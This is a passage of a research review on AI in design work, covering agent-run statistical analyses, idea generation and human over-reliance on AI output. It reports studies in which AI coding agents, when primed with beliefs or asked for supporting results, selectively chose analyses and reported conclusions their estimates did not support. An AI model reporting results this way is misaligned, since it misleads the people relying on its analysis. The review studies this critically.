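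Open-ended requests also risk turning up patterns that are due to chance. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code whether a dataset on 100 people contained any interesting patterns. Claude Code compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest significant result, that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). A dataset with 20 unrelated variables has 190 pairs, and about nine or ten will be significant at the 5% level by chance. A result found this way is a hypothesis to test on new data.

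### One dataset, opposing conclusions

Competent analysts can disagree even when none of them makes a mistake. In a 2018 study, 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated this kind of study with AI agents. They used the red-card data, a trial of AI help for programmers and a long-running US election survey. For each dataset, they fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and let the agents choose the rest of the analysis. They varied the model (two from Anthropic and two from the Qwen family) and the prompt, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging a search for support. A separate AI auditor reviewed the record of each run and passed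 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

In the election data, even the direction of the effect varied among runs that passed the audit. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the prompt that pushed hardest for support than under the most sceptical one. The choice of model also affected the results. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs under the most aggressive prompt and 23% under the neutral one, which reduced the gap in support between prompts but did not eliminate it. Merely calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

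Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found a larger effect from beliefs alone. They gave Claude Code agents, running Sonnet 4.6, four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. In each agent's prompt, they stated a belief on one side of the dispute and asked for a rigorous analysis, but not for a particular result. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its finding.

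AI agents with opposite beliefs reached systematically different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as that between human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same data. The two sides reported opposing effects even when the immigration figures had been shuffled so that no real link remained.

The anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents got nearly the same results in the first round, but their results diverged as they chose what to try next. In one case, two agents got almost the same negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent treated it as possibly distorted by differences between countries and added controls. Either response would look sensible to a reviewer. The results diverged further when one final model was chosen out of 100.

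Most of the reports passed review. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 (86%). People with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report, and 31 (78%) passed by majority vote. The reviewers often disagreed, so a pass is only moderate evidence that an analysis was sound. They also judged a short summary of the chosen method, which didn't describe the other 99 attempts.

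A third study, on the same immigration data, partly contradicts this. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, told Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. This changed some of the agents' methods but made no detectable difference to their average estimates or verdicts.

The procedure probably explains part of the disagreement. Miao's agents had to try 100 models and report one, while Alizadeh's agents decided how many to run, and the researchers averaged all the estimates. Alizadeh's team also compared believers with neutral agents, which is a smaller contrast than believers with opponents. The two studies also used different models. A stated belief seems most dangerous when the agent can search at length and then choose one result to report.

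Asking the agents to look for support had a much clearer effect on one of them. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code found in favour of it in 18 of 20 runs, up from two under the ordinary prompt, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex went only from three to five. The share of Claude Code's conclusions that cited a rule it had set in advance for what would count as support fell from half to two in 20. The hospital could write that rule itself before anyone sees the data.

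The wording of a request can also distort how AI interprets finished statistics. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model fixed summaries of results with different instructions. When asked to be as brutally critical as possible, the model cast unwarranted doubt on a genuine effect in 29 of 30 responses. It never did so when the request was neutral. When a study was too small to settle the question and the model was asked to look for anything significant, it confidently stated in all 30 responses that there was no effect. A manager who asks AI to harshly criticize the team's findings may therefore get criticism that the data don't justify. Another AI model scored the responses, so the exact counts are less certain than the pattern.

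### Using agents to show the spread of results

The same agents can also show how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether text reminders reduced missed appointments. An analyst has to decide whether a same-day cancellation counts as missed, which clinics to include and which earlier months to compare with. The team can have many agents analyse the data independently, record every analysis the agents try, discard those with serious errors, and order the remaining results from lowest to highest. If nearly all show a fall, the managers needn't worry much about these choices. If a third show a rise, the team should tell them before presenting any one result.

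Miao and colleagues did this for the immigration question, using some agents with opposing beliefs and some neutral ones. Of more than 6,000 analyses, 4,392 passed review, and 71% of those gave a negative estimate. The choice of immigration measure mattered. Analyses based on the number of immigrants already in a country leaned strongly negative, while those based on new arrivals leaned positive. Experts can therefore address the specific question of which measure to use, rather than a vague dispute about methods.

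They also propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run on the same data:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher)

If only three of 200 analyses show a fall in missed appointments as large as the one the team reports, the m-value is 2 × 3/200 = 0.03. The p-value concerns what would happen if the same analysis were run on new data, while the m-value concerns what would happen if the same data were analysed differently. A result can be statistically significant even though few other analyses of the same data produce one as extreme. One human analysis of immigration had a z of −12.2, which is highly significant by the usual test, but an m-value of 0.03.

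For the immigration question, the middle 95% of estimates spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's 95% confidence interval. The choice of analysis therefore added more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents. The exercise cost about $100, which most design teams could afford.

Of the 897 results that human researchers had reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the agents' analyses. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with selective reporting. But about 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, so some results may look extreme only because people choose different models than the agents do.

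Bertran and colleagues also suggest giving agents the published description of one analysis and letting them fill in whatever it leaves out. When they tried this with one team's red-card analysis, the agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the undocumented choices had made little difference. A hospital could run the same test on a consultant's report if it had the data.

The spread of results depends on which models, prompts and beliefs the team uses, and a poor analysis that passes review counts as much as an excellent one. An unusual result may be the best one, for instance because its analyst knew that one clinic had changed how it recorded cancellations. Agents can also make the same mistake. If they all drop the patients who fall exactly on a cut-off, as Claude did with the Moorfields data, their results may agree closely and all be wrong. The team is more likely to find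 that error by counting those patients itself than by running more agents.

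## Framing the problem, generating ideas and choosing a design

Sound research findings don't determine what the hospital should build. If the team trusts its finding that patients hold on to appointments for fear of losing their place, it could ask how to make giving up a slot feel safe, and promise that anyone who rebooks will keep their place. It could ask how to make rebooking quicker, and add a rebooking button. Or it could ask how clinics can cope when patients don't come, and overbook, which makes the patients who do come wait longer. All three questions fit the finding, and there is no reference standard for choosing among them.

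Researchers have mostly studied these stages through idea contests and short laboratory tasks. Almost nobody builds the resulting ideas, so researchers measure how highly people rate them and how much the ideas differ from each other.

### Deciding which problem to solve

Few experiments test AI on framing a problem. The closest evidence comes from a contest about reusing and recycling materials, in which one task was to name unmet needs. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, reanalysed the answers. They used embeddings to calculate the average similarity between answers, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same. The average was 0.25 for needs that people named and between 0.45 and 0.64 for those produced with GPT-4, depending on the prompt. A hospital that asks a chatbot why patients miss appointments may likewise get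 a long list in which half the entries are variations on forgetting.

Terwiesch and colleagues also tried leaving the choice of problem to people. They gave GPT-4o 100 product ideas from students and asked it for different solutions to the problem behind each one. This worked particularly well at varying the ideas, but the variety of problems came from the students. The hospital could do the same by collecting problems from clerks and patients and asking AI for solutions to each.

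De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Innovating with Generative AI* that some problems are out of reach for a system trained on text. They point to lead users, people whose needs are so extreme that they have had to invent their own solutions. A modest example is a patient who has her daughter ring the clinic the second the lines open. She knows things about the booking system that nobody has written down. De Freitas and colleagues recommend fieldwork to find people like her. They base their argument on older research into innovation and don't report a test comparing AI with fieldwork.

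### The pull of the first example

Once the team has a question, the first option it sees can limit the others it comes up with. Design researchers call this design fixation. In a classic set of experiments, Jansson and Smith gave some participants a design problem with an example solution and others the problem alone. Both groups produced a similar number of designs, but those who had seen the example produced designs more like it. If a manager opens the hospital's meeting with a screenshot of another hospital's calendar, the team's ideas may well all be calendars.

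Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, tested whether an AI image generator helps people avoid copying an example they have seen. They asked 60 people with visual design experience to sketch as many chatbot avatars as they could in 20 minutes. Everyone saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. A third of the participants could use Midjourney V4 for inspiration, a third could use Google Images, and a third had neither.

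Participants who used Midjourney copied more of the example than those who had no tool. According to the study's statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about a quarter of the example's features without any tool and about a third with either tool. Midjourney users also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas, though the evidence is weaker for number and variety. The model gave a 76% probability that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches and an 86% probability that it reduced their variety. Some participants switched from copying the example to copying the AI's pictures.

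Google Images had a similar harmful effect, so part of the problem is probably looking at finished pictures during a timed task. After adjusting for the time people spent sketching, the researchers found little evidence that Midjourney reduced the number of sketches.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Fixation affects one person's ideas, but AI can also make different people's ideas more alike, even when each person does better work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story. One group worked alone, one could request a single story idea from GPT-4, and one could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing about the groups.

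When writers had one AI idea available, their stories scored 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness (roughly, whether the story could become a publishable book). With five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Writers who scored lowest on a word test of creativity gained most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

But the AI-assisted stories were more similar to each other. The increase was about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but readers as a group get less variety.

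A booking page differs from a story, and the hospital loses little if its design resembles another hospital's. It loses more if five of its designers each ask the same model for ideas and all bring versions of the same idea to the meeting.

### Newer experiments, and ways to restore variety

Both of those studies used models that are now several generations old, and later results are more mixed. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* reports a laboratory experiment in which 192 students designed a poster to promote a rural county. AI made their first ideas more novel, whether or not they were design students, and the researchers concluded that it reduced fixation. This seems to contradict the avatar study, but that study counted features copied from an example, while the poster experiment had professionals rate novelty. An AI-generated image may impress a judge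 more than a rough sketch.

The AI users also spent four to eight minutes longer on their ideas. When design students used AI to turn an idea into a finished poster, they took 57% longer than those without it, and their posters were no more creative. They reworked a lot, apparently because the AI's way of working didn't fit their own. A field experiment with professional designers and a newer tool had similar results.

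Terwiesch and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on the quality and variety of AI-generated product ideas. They compared 200 ideas from MBA students in 2021 with 200 from GPT-4, all for products that college students could buy for under $50. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each one. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas, but its ideas were slightly less novel and much more alike (an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students).

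Newer models usually produced more varied ideas, but not always. The researchers measured variety as one minus similarity. The students scored 0.77, the original GPT-4 about 0.58 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.76. OpenAI's o3-mini, released later than GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 0.50, partly because it kept proposing desk organisers. None of these models is current, so a team should check how varied the ideas are from whatever model it uses.

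Several remedies worked at least partly:

- Pooling ideas from four companies' models gave 0.76, statistically no different from the students.
- Random personas and practical constraints, such as "the product must fold flat", made GPT-4o's ideas more varied. Adding a Shakespeare sonnet to the prompt did much less.
- Having the model draft short ideas and then revise them to be more different also helped.
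- Generating 1,000 ideas instead of 100 covered nearly as much ground as the students did, although the AI still rarely reached some kinds of idea that they had.

Starting a fresh session for every idea made the ideas much less varied, presumably because the model no longer had its earlier ideas in context and kept generating the same common ones.

Personas are not a dependable fix either. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) presents them as promising, but in the recycling contest, GPT-4's answers were more alike with random personas than without. In *FocusGen* (Choi, Zou and colleagues, 2026), simulated people with different backgrounds each produced a picture for a design brief. The pictures were more varied than those from a generic assistant but less varied than ones based on real people's preferences. The 16 creative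 professionals who tried the system found directions they hadn't expected, but the system also risked stereotyping the audience. Choi and colleagues don't offer it as a substitute for audience research.

The order in which a tool presents ideas and finished pictures may also matter. ChatGPT tends to return a finished picture at once, which encourages the user to polish it. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first shows a grid of ideas drawn from distant subjects, such as mythology and internet culture, and makes a picture only when the user picks one. The study's 24 participants made more novel and varied posters with this system than with ChatGPT.

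Making people sketch their prompts instead of typing them has less support so far. In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026), nine design students tended to produce more ideas when they prompted AI with a sketch, but the results for variety and quality were inconclusive, and the students preferred typing.

### More options, if they arrive in time

The main argument for using AI at this stage is cost. Terwiesch and colleagues estimate that one idea costs a company tens to hundreds of dollars, while an additional idea from a model costs almost nothing. A larger pool should contain a better top idea, and the bad ideas do little harm if the team can discard them. AI can also draw a rough prototype of each idea, and simulated patients can screen out some of the weak ones, within the limits described earlier. De Freitas and colleagues add that people will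 tell a model ideas they wouldn't voice in front of their manager.

In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested when those extra options help. They had 148 teams of three students invent products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 minutes choosing and developing the best, and 10 minutes on a final review. Some teams could use DeepSeek V3.2 only while collecting ideas, some only while choosing, some throughout and some never. Four experts in innovation or industrial design rated the proposals on a seven-point scale.

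Teams with AI during the first stage averaged 4.88, compared with 4.39 for teams without AI. Teams that got it only while choosing averaged 4.52, which was not detectably better than having no AI. Access throughout and early access worked equally well.

Early access to AI gave teams about 20 ideas to choose from instead of four, and they submitted fewer than three proposals on average. Teams with late access had already narrowed down their ideas, but many used the AI to start searching again. Late-access teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, and some of the AI text they submitted never appeared in their team chat.

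A simplified version of the researchers' model shows why timing matters. Suppose idea quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, AI and human ideas are equally good on average, and the team can recognise the best two.

| | Ideas compared | Average quality of what the team keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 56.6 |
| AI before choosing | 20 | 66.4 |
| AI after choosing, with two of its ideas added unexamined | 4 | 53.3 |

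If *M*(*n*) is the average quality of the best *k* out of *n* ideas, *μ* is the average of all ideas, *a* is the number the AI adds early and *r* is the number the team adds late, the advantage of early access is:

[*M*(*n* + *a*) − *M*(*n*)] + *r*/(*k* + *r*) × [*M*(*n*) − *μ*]

The first part (9.8 points here) is the benefit of choosing from a larger pool, and the second (3.3 points) is the harm from adding average ideas to good ones. The full model also includes the time to develop each proposal, which late ideas reduce. In the experiment, late access did not measurably lower ratings below those of teams without AI, so its disadvantage was mostly the missed benefit of a larger pool.

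The experiment's setup may have encouraged late additions, because teams knew that quantity would count a little towards their score and the AI was instructed in the second stage to refine ideas, not to produce them. But teams with early access to AI wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 without AI. The hospital's designers might likewise contribute less of what they know about its patients if AI fills the list first.

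### People as the bottleneck

The calculation assumes that the team can tell which ideas are best. If it chooses at random, its picks will average 50 however many ideas it has. If its judgements correlate at 0.4 with real quality, the two ideas it likes best out of 20 will average about 56.5, roughly what a team with perfect judgement would get by choosing the best two of four.

De Freitas and colleagues argue more broadly that many limits on innovation come from how people think and behave in groups, so making ideas easier to generate shifts the difficulty to choosing among them. Even people who say they want creative ideas tend to associate novelty with risk, and they rely more on mental shortcuts when they have a lot to read. A committee with 200 AI-generated booking pages to review may therefore pick a more conventional one than a committee with ten.

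They also warn that evaluators may mistake fluent writing for a good idea. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, and found little sign of it, as people were no more likely to want the products. However, the MBA students may have been unusually good writers, and a result from shoppers rating products may not hold for a tired committee.

Using AI to select ideas doesn't clearly remove the bottleneck. De Freitas and colleagues describe a study of 153 idea contests in which sorting submissions with a prediction model, rather than by expert scores, meant going through 28.4% fewer of them to find all the sponsors' finalists. But most of the improvement came from weighting past human ratings differently, not from the AI's ratings. In a field experiment they cite, AI recommendations without reasons improved screening decisions. When the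 recommendations included written reasons, evaluators examined the submissions less closely and the improvement disappeared.

When Huang and colleagues had ten language models judge the teams' proposals, their judgements reflected the benefit of AI access but not the disadvantage of late timing. An organisation that uses AI both to produce and to rank ideas could make the same mistake without knowing it.

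Expert ratings are also an unreliable standard. Even the average of the four experts' ratings in that study had a reliability of only 0.44, where 1 would mean no disagreement. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes an idea for adapting the screens of medical record systems to each staff member's role. One evaluator gave it a low score for innovation because hospitals already do this. An AI judge imitating that evaluator agreed. Another, based on the evaluators as a group, described the idea in much the same way but applied a lower threshold for innovation, and more accurate AI wouldn't settle which threshold is right.

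### What experts add

Practitioners usually say that people must frame problems and choose designs because people know the organisation, can weigh harms and will be accountable for the result. These reasons are plausible, but the experiments above barely test them.

Knowledge of the organisation probably matters most in framing the problem. A clerk may know that two clinics share a waiting list, which makes it impossible to promise patients they will keep their place. The team could put that fact into a prompt, but only if somebody thinks to mention it. The experiment with the students' problems supports letting people choose what to solve, though it measured variety, not whether the problems were worth solving. None of these experiments compared people who knew an organisation well with people or models that had only a written brief.

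Weighing harms is even further from what researchers have tested. The hospital could charge patients for missed appointments, which might reduce the number missed but also keep some poorer patients from booking at all. Deciding how many missed appointments the fee must prevent to justify one patient going without care is a question of values, and a contest to combine shoes with a map involves no such judgement. High ratings for AI's product ideas therefore don't show that AI would handle this choice well, or that the hospital's managers would.

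Even if AI would choose equally well, a person has to make the decision because someone must be responsible for it. Patients and regulators can demand an explanation from a manager, but they can't usefully demand one from a model. The manager may still choose badly, especially if they overestimate AI, as product managers at IBM often did.

In a proper test, experts and AI would separately frame the same problem and choose designs. Researchers would then build those designs and compare the results for real patients. Companies rarely build the ideas they reject, so they seldom learn whether a rejected idea would have been better.

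## How often people accept wrong AI output

Most plans for using AI in research rely on a person to catch its mistakes. In the hospital project, a researcher would check the AI's codes against the transcripts, and the managers would question its summary before choosing a design. Researchers have tested how well people catch mistakes by showing them AI output with known errors.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the established terms for two kinds of over-reliance. An error of commission is acting on a system's wrong advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system raised no alert.

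Nearly all the evidence is about errors of commission, because an experimenter can easily plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it. Experimenters could also test for omissions, for example by deleting two patients from a summary of twelve interviews and counting how many reviewers notice. None of the experiments below did anything like this, although omissions are the hardest errors to notice.

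### Why people go along with the AI

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, especially if it is plausible. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) cites a test in which analysts listed different topics depending on whether they had seen a language model's list.

Fluent wording probably adds to this. Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people treat confident, fluent answers as authoritative and so don't feel the doubt that would make them stop and think. Their study didn't test wording separately, because the chatbot always sounded confident. But the field experiment that De Freitas and colleagues cite is consistent with their argument, since evaluators examined submissions less closely when the AI's recommendations came with written reasons.

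People accept wrong AI output partly because accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, while rejecting it takes thought and perhaps a better answer. Chat assistants often list many suggested edits and offer to make them all. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave each student eight AI suggestions, half of them flawed, and had them decide on each one separately. Even so, 31% of the students accepted all eight. These students typically spent 53 seconds on their decisions, compared with two minutes for the others.

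*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people anchored more on AI advice when they had less time to decide.

When an AI system is more accurate, its remaining errors can be harder to catch. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review which found that people made more over-reliance errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the AI codes the hospital's first ten transcripts well, the researcher will probably read the last two less carefully.

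### When the AI suggests the codes

The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues is the closest to research practice. It used 200 excerpts from group discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and a codebook of 20 codes that community workers had written. Five people coded each excerpt without help. Other groups of five coded the same excerpts while seeing codes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B. The suggestions appeared as a list, a list labelled as coming from AI, or answers already highlighted on the form. Across this experiment and a smaller test on discussions in Boston, 410 online workers produced more than 7,000 annotations.

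In the New York tests, people took longer with suggestions (66 to 91 seconds per excerpt) than on their own (54 seconds), though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the community better, but they did about as well on simple check questions as those who worked alone.

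Without suggestions, the majority of each group of five applied 40% of the codes GPT-4 had chosen. When people could see GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. People adopted suggestions even when they knew the suggestions came from AI.

The change was large enough to alter a finding. People working alone applied the code "Basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, making it the least common personal motive for getting vaccinated. People who saw GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19, making it tied for second most common. A health department that relied on the second count might fill its leaflets with statistics even though the people it wanted to reach had rarely mentioned them.

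### How the AI's measured accuracy rises

The suggestions also affect any later test of the AI. If the people whose codes serve as the reference standard saw the model's codes first, the test partly compares the model's output with itself.

The usual measure is the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match. For a single code it is:

2 × passages that both the AI and people gave the code / (passages the AI gave it + passages people gave it)

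Suppose the AI applies the code "phone line busy" to 50 patient comments. People who code the comments without seeing the AI's suggestions apply it to 40, including 20 of the AI's 50. The AI's F1 score is 2 × 20 / (50 + 40), or 0.44. Another group sees the AI's suggestions, accepts 42 of the 50, and also applies the code to the 20 comments that only the first group had picked. The score becomes 2 × 42 / (50 + 62), or 0.75. The AI appears much more accurate, although its codes haven't changed. The complaint also seems more common, with 62 comments instead of 40.

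In the New York data, GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when it was scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, and Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For a code about trust and relationships, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

A second model would not have exposed the problem. Schroeder's team found an agreement score of 0.62 between Llama's codes and GPT-4's, higher than either model's score with unaided people. Agreement between reviewers who saw the same suggestions doesn't rule out the problem either. Beck and colleagues cite research which found that people who label text from scratch make fairly random errors, while those who correct a machine's labels make more systematic ones. Systematic errors don't cancel out in a count the way random errors partly do.

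These results don't prove that the assisted codes were worse. The task was subjective, and unaided people often disagreed with each other. Some of them may have misread a codebook that GPT-4 applied sensibly, and the expert in Liu and colleagues' study liked AI codes about as often as human ones. But a team that has only the assisted codes can't tell whether the AI improved people's judgement or replaced it. The participants were crowdworkers with no connection to the community, and Schroeder and colleagues say that specialists might be less easily swayed. Both models are old, and newer models that write more convincingly may well sway people more.

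### Questions with a right answer

Shaw and Nave used puzzles in which the intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven puzzles alone, and 238 others could consult a GPT-4o chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct (25 percentage points higher) and 31.5% when it was wrong (14 points lower, although the abstract gives 15).

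These results include the puzzles for which people never opened the chat, nearly half of the total, although Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) presents them as the results for people who consulted the chatbot. The effect on people who did consult it must therefore have been larger.

The paper gives two figures for how often people accepted wrong answers, so reports of it differ. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time and its right ones 92.7% of the time. Across all three experiments, they followed wrong answers 73.2% of the time. Both figures for wrong answers exclude people who didn't consult the chatbot. If we include them, people in the first experiment adopted roughly 42% of the wrong answers available to them.

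These rates also overstate the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, so some people who "followed" it would have given the same answer without it. People working alone got more than half of their answers wrong too. The 14-point drop is therefore a better measure of the harm.

Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who got more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted when people were paid for accuracy. That study's AI was designed to be almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a reliable system. A design team's correct finding is sometimes "we don't know why these patients stopped coming", which may be harder to reach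 once a chatbot has supplied a reason.

In the second experiment, half the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. They followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit (72% against 75%), but they were less likely to find the right answer when they rejected its advice. Paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right helped, but they still followed 58% of the wrong answers they consulted.

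Despite all this, people with the chatbot did better on average than those without it, at about 51% correct against 46%. If the chatbot is right a share *q* of the time, and people use it as they did here, the average gain in percentage points is:

25.2 × *q* − 14.3 × (1 − *q*)

This is positive whenever *q* is above about 36%. Even uncritical users therefore gain from a system that is usually right, which is a fair argument for automating more of the research. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If the AI correctly summarises nine minor complaints but gets the main reason for missed appointments wrong, the hospital may still build the wrong thing.

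### Easy and hard errors to spot

People catch some types of error much more often than others. In an experiment cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026, Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers wrote the "AI" figures themselves, basing the errors on ones that language models had made, so the experiment tests the people checking and not any model.

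Each person saw ten tables and decided whether the AI's figure for each was right. People caught 82% of mistyped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of mistakes that required understanding the reporting rules. These rates come from very few tables, and nobody did the task without suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the low 31% rate is due to trust in AI and how much to a difficult rule. On another difficult table, the AI's figure was correct, but only 21% of people recognised that it was.

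The hospital's reviewers would probably notice if an AI system miscopied 12% as 21% from a study of text reminders, but they would be less likely to notice that the study counted same-day cancellations as missed appointments, which the hospital doesn't do.

Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They let more errors through than the other participants, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others). The abstract emphasises the missed errors, which is reasonable if a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary correction.

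Attitudes to AI made a clearer difference. About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about their views on AI a week earlier, and those who viewed it favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Shaw and Nave also found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. This could be a problem for companies, because the employees who volunteer to run a new AI tool are probably those who like AI most.

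The experiment by Tao and colleagues used a task closer to planning a research project. Students wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data, and GPT-4.1 suggested improvements. The experimenters had it put a flaw in half of them, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source or an illogical reading of possible results. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones, so they could tell the two apart, but not well. Having to write a reason for each decision reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions to 41%.

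The students' reasons show how people come to accept flawed suggestions. One student accepted the invented references because "extra evidence always nice". The student relied on this principle, which is usually right, without checking whether the references existed. A hospital team could accept "segment the patients by age" in the same way, because segmenting users is generally good practice, even if nothing in its interviews suggests that age matters.

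People become more cautious when they see the AI fail, but only slightly. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. The participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. As errors rose, the average bid fell from 27 cents to 24 and then 21. In Beck's experiment, starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones made no difference to how people judged the rest, perhaps because nobody told them that those figures were wrong. Design researchers are usually in the same position, because a misread interview is harder to spot than a crooked diagram and may never be discovered.

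### Does expertise protect?

Most of these participants were students or online workers. A researcher with ten years' experience might do much better, but there don't seem to be any experiments that plant errors in AI output and test whether working design researchers find them.

Studies that did involve researchers, such as those of DeTAILS and human-checked data extraction, didn't count how many of the AI's errors people caught.

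Kahn and colleagues provide indirect evidence from another profession. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had attended university. Each person had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side. They then received advice that they believed came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

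The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training in military decisions and AI may explain the difference between the groups, but say they can't prove it.

Other explanations are possible. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who can do a task have more reason to trust their own answers, and adjusting for practice scores may not entirely remove this difference. The public also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part in 2025. The cadets are students too, so the result is weak evidence about people with long careers.

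Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, so over-reliance wasn't the main problem. A team that trains its researchers to distrust AI could therefore lose good suggestions along with bad ones, although the cadets followed less bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

| Study | What people judged | Wrong output they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Puzzle answers they had asked for | 80% |
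| Tao and colleagues, no reasons required | Suggestions for a research proposal | 65% |
| Beck and colleagues, errors against the rules | Figures from company reports | 69% |
| Beck and colleagues, mistyped digits | Figures from company reports | 18% |
| Kahn and colleagues, public | Aircraft, after giving their own answer | 18% |
| Kahn and colleagues, cadets | Aircraft, after giving their own answer | 8% |

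The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but people accepted wrong output least often when they could see the mistake on the screen or had already committed to an answer. Researchers reviewing AI interpretations of interviews usually have neither advantage, because the evidence is spread over hundreds of pages and they often read the AI's version first. Knowing the patients and the subject should help them spot misreadings that an outsider would miss. That knowledge probably helps less against anchoring on the AI's version, and a busy expert with twelve transcripts to check has the same reasons to save effort as anyone else.

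### Losing the skill to check

Researchers may get worse at catching AI mistakes if they stop doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence is a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Shaw and Nave cite it as a sign that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can get worse at working without it. The detection rate fell by six percentage points after several months of AI use, according to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site summarising the International AI Safety Report 2026.

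The site's explanation for the fall, that doctors accept AI output without checking it, can't account for worse results when no AI is running. Lack of practice is a more likely cause, or a habit of waiting for the system to point something out. Because the study was observational, it also can't exclude other causes, such as a change in the patients or the workload.

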